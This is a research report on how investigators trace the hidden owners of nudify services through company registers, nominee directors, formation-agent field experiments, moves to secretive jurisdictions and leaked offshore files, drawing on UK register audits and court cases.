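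Cutting off a service doesn't compensate anyone or stop the operator from opening another. Some laws also have to be enforced against a person. Minnesota banned nudification services in May 2026, and Ding and colleagues quote the law as applying to a person who "owns or controls" the website or app. Enforcing it against a hidden operator requires identifying them, and the quickest way to do that may be through the records of a host or payment firm that has just closed the operator's account.

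## Whether registers name the right person

Investigators may find a company's name in a host's records or a website's footer. To identify the operator, they then depend on an ownership register, where the information usually comes from the company itself. The search can miss the operator in five ways: no company exists, the site names a company that isn't its own, the register lists a nominee, the filing is false, or the listed owner is another company in a place that keeps owners secret.

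### No company exists

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the company identified members of a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft accuses them of reselling illicit access to AI services, which customers used to make fake sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten people without knowing their names. According to CyberScoop, it could identify them only by the websites and tools they used. A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and in January 2025 the court unsealed the case. Members then used online channels that Microsoft was monitoring to speculate about who the ten defendants were. One anonymous post joked that a member known as "Fiz" had leaked his own first name on two coding sites, and another linked to a LinkedIn profile with a matching name.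 Microsoft's lawyers also received emails from suspected members who blamed other members.

On 27 February 2025 Microsoft filed an amended complaint that named four people in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The company said it had also identified two people in the United States, but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

Microsoft doesn't mention a company or an ownership register in its account, or explain how it confirmed the names. Members of the group had good reason to blame someone else, so their posts and emails are better as leads than as proof. The approach probably works better against a group whose members know one another and talk online than against someone who runs a site alone. It also carried a risk for the lawyers, whose personal details and photographs some members published.

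### The site names somebody else's company

A register records who owns a company but not which websites the company runs. If BS Europe's denial is true, its entry in Estonia's register could be fully accurate and still lead an investigator to the wrong person. Even with better ownership data, the investigator would need evidence from outside the register, such as a payment account or a hosting contract, that connects the company to the site.

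An impostor might also tamper with a real company's entry. In March 2026 Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank, reported that a flaw in the Companies House website had for five months let outsiders open any registered company's private dashboard. The outsiders could see directors' home addresses and change company and director details.

### The register lists a nominee

Paying someone to pose as a company's owner can be cheap. Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use "muppets" to commit corporate fraud* (2025) describes British women who became company directors through offers on Facebook. One post promised £450 each time, up to four times, and dozens of people responded. The woman who posted it had nine definite and 14 possible past appointments as a director. Typically she served for a few months, then a resident of the Philippines replaced her, and later the company was dissolved.

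The organisers used these companies to claim tax incentives they were not entitled to. They needed British directors because the tax authority had limited the incentives to companies that had them. Each woman declared she controlled her companies when she was only following instructions. Tax Policy Associates believes the women knew nothing about the tax fraud, but making a false declaration intentionally or recklessly is itself a crime.

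Companies House found a similar scheme in March 2026. Criminals had used social media to find people in a community in Northern Ireland, paid them for their personal details and used those details to set up fraudulent companies. The agency began flagging every application from the area for extra checks.

Neither case involved an AI service, but the method would also suit AI services. Itai Tech's filing, for example, names an owner in Latvia but doesn't show whether she ran anything.

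### The filing is false

Some false entries are obvious jokes. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) notes that the British register has listed directors called Jesus Christ and Darth Vader. A stolen identity does more harm, because the entry looks plausible and leads to someone who may never have heard of the company.

Such theft is common. In the year to March 2026, Companies House removed personal data from 77,900 incorporation documents because someone had used it without consent. It also kept 26,797 suspicious filings off the register, up from 10,588 the year before. The increase probably reflects better detection as well as more attempts.

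### The owner is another company

In its 2018 analysis of British filings, Global Witness counted more than 10,000 companies that named as their owner a foreign company that was probably not eligible to be named. Of these, 72% had links to a secrecy jurisdiction, a country or territory whose law lets company owners stay hidden from outsiders. Anyone who follows the ownership chain there has to start a new search, perhaps with a register they can't read.

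Some ownership chains never reach a person. The same analysis found 328 companies that appeared to control themselves through circular structures. The Tax Justice Network explains how one person can build such a circle. He sets up company A, which sets up and owns company B, and then he transfers his shares in A to B. Each company now owns the other, and no person appears in the chain. He remains the beneficial owner because he still manages the bank accounts and signs the contracts, but finding him requires looking beyond the shareholdings.

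### An experiment with formation agents

Formation agents are well placed to prevent false filings and hidden owners because they deal with the client before the company exists. Under international rules, they should find out who the client is. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether they do.

The researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted to set up a company. They found 3,773 agents in 182 countries through Google searches and sent them 7,466 emails. Every email asked for confidentiality and gave ordinary reasons for wanting a company, such as lower taxes and limited liability. It also asked which identity documents the agent would need. The agents did not know they were part of a study.

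A later paper by members of the same team, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, counts 7,146 emails and gives the full results. About 61% of the emails received no answer. The 2,781 replies divide as follows:

- 22% offered a company without asking for any identity document.
- About 26% wanted a copy of an identity document, such as a passport, but did not require anyone to certify it.
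- About 25% asked for a certified copy.
- About 27% refused the business.

The first two groups together make up the 48% of replies that, according to *Global Shell Games*, failed to ask for proper identification.

To learn what influences agents, the researchers randomly assigned each one a version of the email. The control version came from a low-risk customer. Other versions came from a customer who posed a high corruption risk because he worked in government procurement in a corrupt country, or from one with a possible link to terrorism. Some emails mentioned the international rules, sometimes along with the penalties for breaking them, and some offered to pay extra for secrecy. Because the assignment was random, differences in the answers should be due to the wording and not to the kind of agent.

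The corruption-risk customer received fewer replies, but agents who replied were also less likely to ask for certified documents. The possible terrorist received fewer replies and fewer offers of an anonymous company, but agents also asked this customer for identity documents less often. One agent offered anonymity for an extra $25. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that mentioning the rules made no significant difference, while offering to pay a premium reduced compliance.

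### Havens did better than rich countries

The most surprising result was that untraceable companies were easier to get in rich countries than in tax havens. The researchers calculated how many agents a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered such a company. This average is 1/*p*, where *p* is the share of emails that lead to an offer, so a rate of 5% means 20 approaches. The average was more than 25 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues used data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries and also found firms in OECD countries significantly less compliant.

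This calculation counts agents who did not reply as compliant, which overstates compliance in countries where few agents reply. In the United States, 78% of emails received no reply, perhaps because many agents serve only domestic customers. Of the 660 replies from American agents, 274 (about 42%) offered a company with no identity check.

Regulation is the most likely reason for the havens' better record. Several countries that regulate formation agents had near-perfect results, while the United States did not license them. Findley and colleagues add that the havens had probably tightened their rules under pressure from FATF and the United States. When they compared agents' behaviour with a database of national laws, stricter laws were associated with better compliance but explained only about 17% of the variation in compliance between countries.

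The experiment has some limits as evidence about nudify services. The exchanges ended before anyone bought a company, so some agents might have asked for a passport later. A passport also identifies only the client, who could be a nominee. Agents in tax havens did better at collecting names, but an agent there who keeps a certified copy of the passport has complied with the rules even if no victim or journalist can see it.

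### A second round ten years later

The team repeated the experiment in 2020–21, after FATF had revised its standards and several countries had opened public registers. The team sent about 5,400 emails, contacting each agent at least three times instead of twice.

| Outcome, as a share of emails | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Offer with no identity document | 8.7% | 10.0% |
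| Uncertified document requested | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Certified document requested | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |

Findley and colleagues conclude that compliance had not improved and may have worsened. The fall in requests for certified documents supports this conclusion, but refusals rose by almost as much, and a refusal also leaves the customer without a company. The combined share of emails that led to a refusal or a request for any kind of document barely changed, from 30.4% to 29.2%. The two samples also differ, because some agents had closed and the second search for agents was more thorough.

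Public registers could not have improved these results directly. The experiment measured whether agents ask for documents, and the new registers mostly accepted an owner's name without proof.

A companion study, *Banking Bad*, requested bank accounts for shell companies and found that the banks' responses depended very little on how risky the customer looked. A bank's file on a nudify company may therefore be less reliable than the law intends.

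### Audits of the British register

Britain's register is the easiest to audit because anyone can download it. Global Witness examined the register as of March 2018. About 87% of companies reported at least one owner, and more than 335,000 declared that they had none. More than 9,000 companies belonged to people who each controlled over 100 companies. More than 208,000 had their registered office at a "company factory", an address that thousands of companies may share.

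Six years later the gaps were still large. Jofre and Knobel (2025), in *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register*, analysed June 2024 data on 6.1 million companies and other entities and found that 1.2 million, or 20%, listed no individual owner. Of these, 93% had no ownership record, and the rest listed only other entities. One listed 18.

Some of these companies may lawfully have no one above the 25% threshold or qualify for an exemption, and the data may contain errors. But most British companies have one or two owners, and any company with three or fewer shareholders must have someone above 25%. Lawful reasons are therefore unlikely to explain all the gaps.

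One individual appeared as the owner of 1,296 entities. Earlier investigations had linked this person to a formation agent that sells shelf companies, which are dormant companies kept for resale. Another entity had 41 owners who each claimed between 25% and 50% of the votes, which is impossible. It was a "right to manage" company, a type that flat-owners use to run their building, so the residents probably misunderstood the form. A simple check that the votes added up to no more than 100% would have caught the mistake.

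Both audits looked for missing, impossible or odd entries, but neither took a sample of ordinary-looking entries and established who really controlled the companies. The audits therefore can't show what share of the register names the wrong person. A nudify company with one plausible owner, one address and a complete set of filings would have passed both, even if someone else controlled it.

### Compulsory identity checks

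The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave Companies House powers to check information it previously had to accept. Identity verification, the most important reform, began as a voluntary service in April 2025 and became compulsory on 18 November 2025.

Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) explains how identity verification works. Directors must verify their identity before setting up a company or joining the board of an existing one. New owners and controllers have 14 days to do so. People already in these roles had to verify during a 12-month transition period, in most cases when their company filed its yearly confirmation that its details were up to date. People can verify through the government's online sign-in service or an authorised agent, and those who pass receive a personal code to attach to each of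 their roles.

Identity verification progressed slowly at first. Spotlight on Corruption obtained figures showing that Companies House sent 983,000 non-compliance letters between November 2025 and May 2026, when 183,000 controlling shareholders were in default. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reports that only 55% of directors and 42% of owners and controllers had told the agency of their verified identity by the end of June.

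By 11 November 2026, before the transition ended, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their yearly confirmation, and another 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement, according to *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026). If these percentages apply to the whole register, the second group contains more than 600,000 companies. The 12 million verified appointments represent fewer than 12 million people, because one person can hold several positions.

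The checks have made the register more accurate. They led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 wrong addresses for owners and controllers. These figures cover honest mistakes as well as lies, so they don't show how many hidden owners the checks uncovered.

Penalties have been small so far. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports the agency's first convictions under the new rules, in September 2026. A court fined three directors £80, £166 and £307, plus costs. Two had acted without verifying their identities, and both had completed the check by the hearing. The third had allowed one of them to continue acting as a director. All three were people in Britain whom the authorities could find and summon, unlike a typical operator of a nudify service.

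The system also relies partly on the kind of business that did badly in *Global Shell Games*. By the end of March 2026, authorised agents had carried out 783,000 verifications, about a fifth of the total. These agents must be based in Britain and supervised under anti-money-laundering rules, which should make them more careful than the average firm in the experiment. But supervision can fail. Companies House describes a case in which three connected British companies helped overseas clients register more than 11,000 companies without proper checks. The High Court eventually wound up all three.

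### A verified person may not be in control

An identity check can establish that a named person exists and that this person, not an impostor, took the check, but it can't establish whether they control the company. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) gives the example of a relative who no longer runs a family business but still approves its major decisions. A passport would not show that influence, so the evidence would have to come from bank records, messages or people who work there.

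A nominee with a genuine passport passes the check as easily as a real owner. The table applies this distinction to each way a search can fail.

| Why the search misses the operator | What identity verification changes |
|---|---|
| No company exists | Nothing |
| The site names somebody else's company | Little, though the company's real owner may be easier to contact |
| The register lists a nominee | It confirms that the nominee exists, but not who gives the orders |
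| The filing is false | It makes invented people and stolen identities much harder to use |
| The owner is another company | Little so far, because the checks don't yet cover the officers of corporate owners |

Tax Policy Associates predicted in February 2025 that the checks would lead fraudsters to hire more real people as nominees. Inventing a director had been cheaper, but the checks would make that difficult. Some early evidence supports this prediction. Biometric Update's *Mandatory identity verification for UK companies goes live* quotes the fraud expert Graham Barrow as saying that British proxy directors had already become significantly more common and that people were accepting just £500 for the role. No published count of nominees exists, so the size of the increase is unknown.

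A fee of £500 (about $658) would hardly deter a successful nudify service. The sites in Indicator's audit earned up to about $420,000 a year on average, and at that level the fee would be less than 0.2% of revenue. For a site that earned a tenth as much, it would still be less than 2%.

The think tank wants Companies House to warn new directors more clearly and make them type out a statement that they understand the penalties for fronting a company. It also wants well-publicised prosecutions, which might deter some recruits but could also punish people who are victims. One reader of the think tank's article replied that an acquaintance with a learning disability was probably being exploited in this way and needed protection.

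Threats are also weaker against nominees abroad. Tax Policy Associates (2025) points out that foreign directors are likely to ignore British fines and in practice won't face prosecution. In its earlier article, it expected fraudsters to prefer British nominees, because a foreign director makes a supposedly British business look suspicious. That suspicion probably matters much less to a nudify service than to someone deceiving the tax office, because the service's customers don't care where the director lives. Both British companies in the ClothOff network listed owners who lived abroad.

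Verification still helps investigators because it should link a person's directorships and expose disqualified directors, according to the government announcement *Notice served on bogus directors as Companies House changes come into force* (2025). Before, the register did not reliably show whether two entries with the same name belonged to one person. A nominee who fronts 50 companies should now stand out, although an organiser can avoid this by using each recruit only a few times, as in the Facebook offer.

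A verified nominee is also a witness whom police or a claimant's lawyer can question, but the nominee may know little. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's book *Global Shell Games* describes a case involving GT Group, a business that formed shell companies, including ones used by launderers for a Mexican drug cartel. A New Zealand court convicted a woman of 74 counts of giving a false address, but soon released her because she clearly knew nothing of any other crime. The rest of the group's conduct was legal in New Zealand.

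### Forged documents and companies run by AI

Identity checks depend on telling real documents from forged ones. Open Ownership's *Predictions and facts* warns that AI image generators make false documents easier to produce and might also defeat facial recognition. It suggests that registers could require some people to show their documents in person, though this would cost everyone involved more. If forgers can reliably beat the online checks, operators will be able to register invented owners again and won't need to pay nominees.

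It is harder to say who owns a company that an AI system runs, because a beneficial owner has to be a human being. When a person uses AI to fill in forms or carry out a fixed plan, that person is still in control. The Tax Justice Network considers a case in which someone asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides to set up companies and run them. The person might hold no shares and make no decisions, so tests of ownership and control could both fail to identify anyone. Open Ownership knew of no company that AI owned and controlled without human involvement, but argued that registers should verify that a listed owner is a real human and is actually the owner.

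The Tax Justice Network proposes that anyone who benefits from a company should count as an owner. Colombia's definition already includes benefits such as a right to dividends. Registers would then need information about companies' bank accounts and payments, as well as their owners' passports.

That change could also help trace nudify services run by people. A developer who privately takes a cut of the profits would count as an owner even without holding shares, and payment records are harder to explain away than a name on a form. But the proposal covers anyone who benefits "in some way", which could include a site's affiliates. A workable law would have to distinguish people who share the profits from people the business merely pays.

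## Whether operators move to secretive jurisdictions

Identity checks improve a register only for the companies on it. Critics of ownership disclosure argue that people with something to hide will register elsewhere, so reform in one country would move abuse without reducing it. If Britain requires an owner's name and another country doesn't, an operator can set up a company in the other country, keep the same website and go on selling to British customers.

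Disclosure rules push operators into secretive jurisdictions only if operators leave when a country starts requiring companies to name their owners, and then carry on elsewhere much as before. Suppose 100 abusive companies are on a register and 40 leave after a reform. If 30 of those operators set up again abroad, the total number of abusive companies falls by only 10. The reform also affects the 60 that stay, because each must now name its owner or lie about who it is.

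### What an operator weighs

An operator choosing where to register a company probably considers the price, the speed, how well the jurisdiction hides owners, and whether banks and payment firms will accept companies registered there. Price and speed are unlikely to stop anyone, since formation agents take orders by email from abroad, and one agent in the *Global Shell Games* experiment offered anonymity for an extra $25.

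Moving to a secretive jurisdiction can make it harder for an operator to take payments, because a bank may ask more questions of a company from a place known for hiding owners. By contrast, Collin and colleagues write that a British company gave people who wanted to open accounts "a sheen of respectability". An operator who accepts only cryptocurrency can ignore the bank's questions, but loses customers who want to pay by card.

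A nudify service can easily move to a secretive jurisdiction by changing only the company named in its terms of service and keeping its staff, servers and web address. The main difficulty is probably that the new company has to apply for its own payment accounts.

*The End of Bank Secrecy* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) describes someone making this kind of choice with much more money. One of France's richest people had $160 million in two undeclared Swiss bank accounts when Switzerland agreed in 2009 to share bank information with France. Her wealth manager, who was secretly recorded, thought it too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or to bring it home, and suggested Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had made such an agreement with France. The money went back to France only after the recordings became public.

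### Bank deposits after tax treaties

The French-Swiss agreement was one of hundreds. In April 2009 the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, though almost a third of that year's treaties were with other havens and did nothing to help the countries losing tax.

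Johannesen and Zucman tested whether depositors responded. They obtained confidential figures for 13 havens, showing for example how much French residents held in Swiss banks in each quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. They then estimated this equation:

log(deposits) = α + β × treaty + pair effect + quarter effect

The treaty variable is 1 once the two countries have an agreement and 0 before. The pair effect removes lasting differences between pairs of countries, such as a shared language, and the quarter effect removes shocks that hit everyone, such as the financial crisis. The coefficient β then measures the change that follows a treaty. It is about −0.116, so deposits fell by 11% (e^−0.116 ≈ 0.89).

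Some of these deposits belonged to multinational companies, which had no reason to react. If tax evaders owned about half of the total, as the researchers assume, evaders' deposits fell by around 22%.

Most of the money seems to have gone to other havens. After each extra treaty a country signed, its residents' deposits rose by 1.2% in havens with which it had no treaty, but did not rise in havens with which it had one. Total deposits in the havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19.

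This is good evidence that people seeking secrecy move to the least cooperative jurisdictions. But on the same assumptions, more than three-quarters of evaders' deposits stayed where they were. The treaties may not have deterred many people, because tax authorities had to name a suspect before they could request information. The United States made only 894 requests under all its tax treaties between 2006 and 2010, although a single Swiss bank admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

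Depositors also reacted to new treaties but not to changes in havens' domestic laws that had the same legal effect, perhaps because the treaties got more publicity. A public register, which shows owners' names to anyone, is a more obvious threat than a treaty, so it could drive away a larger share of the people it covers.

### Scottish limited partnerships

The number of new Scottish limited partnerships fell after they had to name the people who controlled them, which is often cited as a success for disclosure. The rule also makes it possible to test whether operators move elsewhere, because it did not apply to similar partnerships in England and Northern Ireland.

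Weekly figures make it more likely that the rule caused the fall. The government announced the change in June 2017, and it applied from 24 July, according to Nicol (2017), writing for the Law Society of Scotland. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, counted 116 new partnerships in the week of the announcement and 7 in the week the rule began to apply, compared with 131 in that same week a year earlier.

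Numbers then recovered slowly, to a total of 634 in the first six months, or about 24 a week, still more than 80% below the earlier 131 a week. By the end of 2017 the rate was at its lowest in seven years, according to Open Ownership's *Early impacts of public beneficial ownership registers*. A general decline in demand would be unlikely to cause a drop as sudden as the one in July.

Research for The Herald suggested that the rule had merely prompted some people who needed a secretive company to look elsewhere in the UK. FinanceFeeds' *Number of newly registered Scottish Limited Partnerships* reports that English registrations rose as Scottish ones fell. It also cites an estimate that at least 140 English shell companies fronted for websites selling binary options, a form of betting on prices that is often a cover for fraud. The estimate does not show how many of these companies replaced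 Scottish ones.

The government could not fully explain the pattern either. BEIS's *Limited Partnerships* (2018), the business department's response to its consultation, reports that most of the 29 respondents who answered its request for evidence about the trends had no proof linking the partnerships to crime. They did connect the fall in Scotland to the new rule, but nobody could firmly explain a recent rise in Northern Ireland.

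An English partnership was not a perfect substitute for a Scottish one. BEIS explains that only the Scottish kind is a legal person that can own property and sign contracts in its own name. Anyone who switched to an English partnership lost that ability. This may be one reason why not everyone switched, but there is no count of how many former users gave up and how many went abroad.

Operators could also stay and ignore the law. The Herald reports a Global Witness finding that 35% of Scottish partnerships had not completed checks on who owned them, compared with 0.2% of ordinary Scottish companies. Compliance later looked much better. The minister Hollinrake (2022) told Parliament in *Scottish Limited Partnerships* that only 201 of the 8,204 partnerships that Companies House considered active in October 2022 (about 2.5%) had no ownership information, though this may not measure quite the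 same thing as the 35% figure.

### Foreign companies that own British property

Britain's register of overseas entities, opened in 2022, requires foreign companies with British property to name their owners. It is a test of relocation under different conditions, because a company that moves to another jurisdiction can't take its British property with it.

Collin and colleagues estimate that purchases by companies from the 53 tax havens in their study fell by an average of £4.8 million per haven each month, relative to purchases by companies from elsewhere. That adds up to about £5.6 billion by the end of 2023, but only about £550 million without the five havens that account for most purchases. The law followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so sanctions could have caused some of the fall, but the result held when the researchers excluded around ten of the havens most popular with Russians.

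The researchers also looked for buyers who had switched to British shell companies. They marked a British company as suspicious if it showed warning signs such as an owner in a tax haven, an address shared with many other companies or a founding date less than three months before the purchase. They then checked whether these companies bought more property in areas where haven companies had been popular, and found no strong evidence of a shift.

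That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the study can't rule out a sizeable shift. Under the broader of its two definitions of a suspicious company, purchases rose by about 1.4 a month in each affected area. If that estimate is right, the increase comes to almost 120 a month across the 80 or so areas, more than the roughly 95 purchases a month that haven companies stopped making. The increase could be due to chance, since the estimates for the number of properties bought and their value show no clear rise. The study also doesn't measure how many buyers took their money to another country, such as the United Arab Emirates.

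Owners who already had British property mostly kept it. Sales did not increase noticeably, and the number of properties held through havens fell by only about 5% relative to the comparison group. One reason may be that selling was no longer a way to avoid disclosure, since a foreign company that wanted to sell after 28 February 2022 had to register its owners first.

Many owners also had ways to remain hidden without selling. *Catch me if you can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) examined 152,000 properties in England and Wales that foreign entities held in August 2023. For 71% of them, essential information about the owners was missing or not public. Trusts were a major reason, affecting at least 69,000 properties. Another 9,000 to 13,000 belonged to companies that had apparently broken the law by not registering.

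The government said the register was meant to show who owned the foreign company, not who ultimately benefited from the property, and that trust information was for the authorities. Even by that narrower standard, information was missing for 31% of properties. Members of the public have been able to apply for trust information since 2025, according to Companies House's *How the Register of Overseas Entities helps to tackle economic crime* (2026).

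Collin and colleagues also found signs of nominees. On the register, 73% of haven companies led to a named person or a British company, compared with 66% of companies from elsewhere. Without suspected nominees, the figures were 42% and 65%. The researchers suspected anyone with an address in a tax haven, which would wrongly exclude some real owners who live there. Still, the gap suggests that many owners who want secrecy would rather use a nominee than sell. A nudify operator with a British company has the same choice, and a £500 nominee may be less trouble than a new company abroad.

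The researchers contrast the British register with an American programme that began in Manhattan and Miami in 2016. The programme required companies buying expensive homes without a mortgage to report their owners confidentially to the Treasury. An earlier study by the same team found no fall in such purchases. The team believes the British law worked better partly because the public could see the names, but could not test this directly.

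### Where San Francisco's defendants are based

None of these studies covers AI services. The San Francisco City Attorney's amended complaint, filed in March 2025, is the closest thing to a list of nudify operators with known locations. The table shows where the city says each defendant is based and how it believes customers could pay.

| Defendant | Based in | Payment methods alleged |
|---|---|---|
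| Sol Ecom Inc | Florida; main office in Los Angeles | PayPal, other payment apps, cryptocurrency |
| Briver LLC | New Mexico | Credit cards, PayPal, cryptocurrency |
| Itai Tech Ltd | United Kingdom | PayPal, cryptocurrency |
| Defirex OÜ | Estonia | Cards, PayPal, cryptocurrency |
| CodeBionic Labs OÜ | Estonia | Cards, PayPal, other payment apps, cryptocurrency |
| One individual | Estonia | Cards, payment apps, cryptocurrency |
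| Two individuals, acting together | Spain | Bank cards, cryptocurrency |
| One individual | Illinois | Cryptocurrency |
| One individual | China | Cryptocurrency |

None of the five companies is in a classic offshore haven, such as the British Virgin Islands. Three are in Britain or Estonia, where Bellingcat found owners' names in the company registers. This suggests that operators don't always avoid jurisdictions that disclose ownership.

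Large countries can be secretive jurisdictions too, as with the two American companies, since companies formed in the United States no longer have to report their owners to the Treasury. The Tax Justice Network's Financial Secrecy Index scores countries on their laws and practices rather than their reputation. *Who owns offshore real estate* explains that the secrecy scores combine 20 indicators of how easily an investor can hide, such as loopholes in ownership registration and poor cooperation with other countries. But the index covers financial secrecy in general, and a nudify operator may care a great deal about one indicator, such as who can see the company's owner, and very little about most of the others.

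The payment methods fit the idea that a company in a respectable country helps an operator get paid. All five companies allegedly accepted PayPal, and none of the individuals did. Two of the individuals' businesses took only cryptocurrency. This difference could be chance, since there are only nine businesses, or it could arise because the companies are larger.

Being exposed did not make Itai Tech leave Britain. Bellingcat described its register entry in February 2024, and it was still a British company when the city filed the complaint 13 months later. Operators have little reason to change country if they can escape attention by changing a web address, and the clearest move in the complaint is between websites. The city says the two residents of Spain took the "undress" feature off one of their sites in May 2024 and put it on a new one, while assuring customers that prices and functions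 would stay the same.

### Operators who never become defendants

A list of defendants is a poor sample of operators, because a city can only sue people and companies it has found. Suppose 100 operators register in countries with open company registers and another 100 in secretive countries. If investigators identify 40 of the first group and 4 of the second, about 91% of the operators they know of will be registered in countries with open registers, even though only half of all operators are.

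San Francisco's complaint names 50 further defendants as "Does", whom the city hasn't yet identified, and alleges that each is responsible in some way for the violations. Lawyers in California routinely include such placeholders, so the number is not an estimate of how many operators remain hidden.

The New Jersey case against ClothOff contrasts with San Francisco's list. The plaintiff says a company in the British Virgin Islands is behind the service, while the two people she names as its developers apparently live in Belarus, according to New Jersey 101.5. If she is right, the operators have a company in a secretive jurisdiction but don't live there.

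ClothOff's history does not establish that its operators moved to avoid disclosure. Its sites gave British and Estonian names, and a lawsuit later named a British Virgin Islands company. But these attributions conflict, and the British Virgin Islands company could have been there from the start, behind whatever name the footer showed. The sequence could just as well reflect the order in which people found the names.

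Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, has seen deliberate avoidance more directly. Its *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) states that some online services have structured themselves to avoid enforcement, for example by incorporating where companies have to disclose little to the corporate register. Ofcom does not say how many have done so or whether any are nudify services. It made the statement while explaining why fines can be hard to collect, so it probably had the least cooperative companies in mind. Its experience may therefore overstate how common secretive registration is, just as San Francisco's list probably understates it.

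The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey started from busy websites, so it could include operators who weren't defendants. It too found no company registered solely in a transparent jurisdiction, but it could identify companies for only a small share of the sites, and it probably missed the most secretive companies. Overall, the evidence suggests that many operators use secretive jurisdictions or spread their companies across several countries, but it doesn't show how many moved because a register opened.

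### A minimum standard for every country

One reply to the objection is to leave operators no secretive jurisdiction to move to. Johannesen and Zucman argue that a "big bang" agreement covering many countries at once would work better than separate treaties. The OECD had counted a tax haven as compliant once it signed 12 treaties, which gave each haven a reason to sign as few as possible and attract the money leaving the others.

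Ownership registration laws are more widespread than bank treaties were in 2009. Only 24 of the jurisdictions in the Tax Justice Network's assessment still had no such law in February 2026. But an operator needs only one of them, and a jurisdiction without a law can earn fees from companies that other countries have driven away, much as Cyprus gained deposits. As the number of these jurisdictions falls, however, banks can more easily apply extra checks to companies registered there or refuse them. Operators would then have to choose between being named and losing card payments.

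FATF's current standard is too weak to force that choice, because a country can meet it with a register that only the authorities can read. Applying the standard everywhere would therefore help police before it helped victims, and how much it helped police would depend on how well each country checked the names in its register.

### Duties on foreign companies

A country can also make disclosure a condition of doing business there, wherever the company is registered. An operator that still wants that country's customers then can't avoid the duty by moving the company. Germany was among the first countries to apply such a duty to foreign buyers of property, according to Trautvetter, a German tax justice campaigner. Britain's online safety duties also apply to foreign services with users in the country.

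Enforcement of the British property register is unusually effective because a foreign company that hasn't registered can't obtain legal title to a property it buys, and a buyer paying millions of pounds for a house wants that title. Companies House calls the system a "preventative barrier".

A nudify site does not need the state's permission to sell a $10 subscription. A government could still require app stores and payment firms to turn away foreign sellers that have not named their owners. This would make the duty to name owners partly enforceable against services that rely on cards, and it would apply equally to companies in Delaware and the British Virgin Islands.

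The cost would depend on how many businesses the duty covered. The property register had about 31,000 companies in early 2025, while Ofcom regulates more than 100,000, many of them entirely outside Britain. Requiring every foreign website with British customers to name its owners would burden many harmless businesses. A duty limited to companies that sell AI image tools would be cheaper, but an operator could avoid it by describing the sale as something else, as ClothOff did when it had customers buy video-game keys.

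Nominees would be a problem here too, because a foreign company can pay someone to be its named owner as easily as a domestic one can. A duty that relies on payment firms would also not reach sites like those of the defendants in Illinois and China, which allegedly accepted only cryptocurrency.

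## What leaked documents add to registers

When an operator's company is in a jurisdiction that keeps owners secret, a journalist or a victim's lawyer may have no official way to identify its owner. Occasionally someone leaks a formation agent's files to reporters, who can then find the names behind thousands of companies at once. The files may also contain evidence of who gives a company its orders, which even an accurate register lacks.

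### What an agent's files contain

A formation agent's files record the dealings behind a register entry. The Pandora Papers, a 2021 leak from 14 firms that set up offshore companies and trusts, included passports, bank statements, tax declarations, property contracts and the due diligence questionnaires on which agents record who their clients are. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), a network of reporters, obtained the files. More than 4.1 million of them were images and emails, according to ICIJ's *Pandora Papers*.

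Leaked documents help most in tracing the person who runs the service from the company's listed owner. If a nominee director signs whatever someone else emails her, the agent's inbox may show who sent the instructions. A passport copy can distinguish two people with the same name. A bank statement or a contract with a web host could connect the company to a particular website.

### How reporters worked through the files

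The Panama Papers, published in April 2016, came from one Panamanian law firm, Mossack Fonseca, which set up shell companies for clients around the world. An anonymous source gave 11.5 million of the firm's documents to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which shared them with ICIJ and more than 100 media partners. The Pandora Papers were slightly larger, at 11.9 million records. They revealed the offshore dealings of more than 330 politicians and senior officials, including 35 country leaders, according to ICIJ's *About Pandora Papers investigation*.

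Only 4% of the Pandora files were spreadsheets, which a computer can easily search and sort. Most of the rest were PDFs, images, emails and recordings. A search for someone's name won't find their scanned passport until software has converted the image to text, and someone still has to work out how the passport's owner relates to a company. The Irish Times' *What are the Pandora Papers?* describes nearly two years of work by more than 600 journalists in 117 countries and territories, which works out to about 20,000 files per journalist.

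ICIJ publishes only part of what it receives. It takes client data from spreadsheets and other structured files and adds it to its public Offshore Leaks Database, according to ICIJ's *Read the Pandora Papers documents* (2021). A victim's lawyer could search that database for an operator's name, but the search would cover only older companies. The two British companies in the ClothOff network date from 2022 and 2023, so neither can appear in the Panama or Pandora files.

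### An agent that couldn't name the owners

In 2018 Süddeutsche Zeitung obtained a second set of Mossack Fonseca's files. It contained 1.2 million emails, passport copies and bank statements, most of them from after the first investigation, according to ICIJ. They cover the period just after the firm discovered the first leak, when it was trying to find out who its clients were.

ICIJ's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm's Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients* reports that two months after Mossack Fonseca discovered the breach, it could not identify the owners of more than 70% of its 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands, or of 75% of its 10,500 active companies in Panama.

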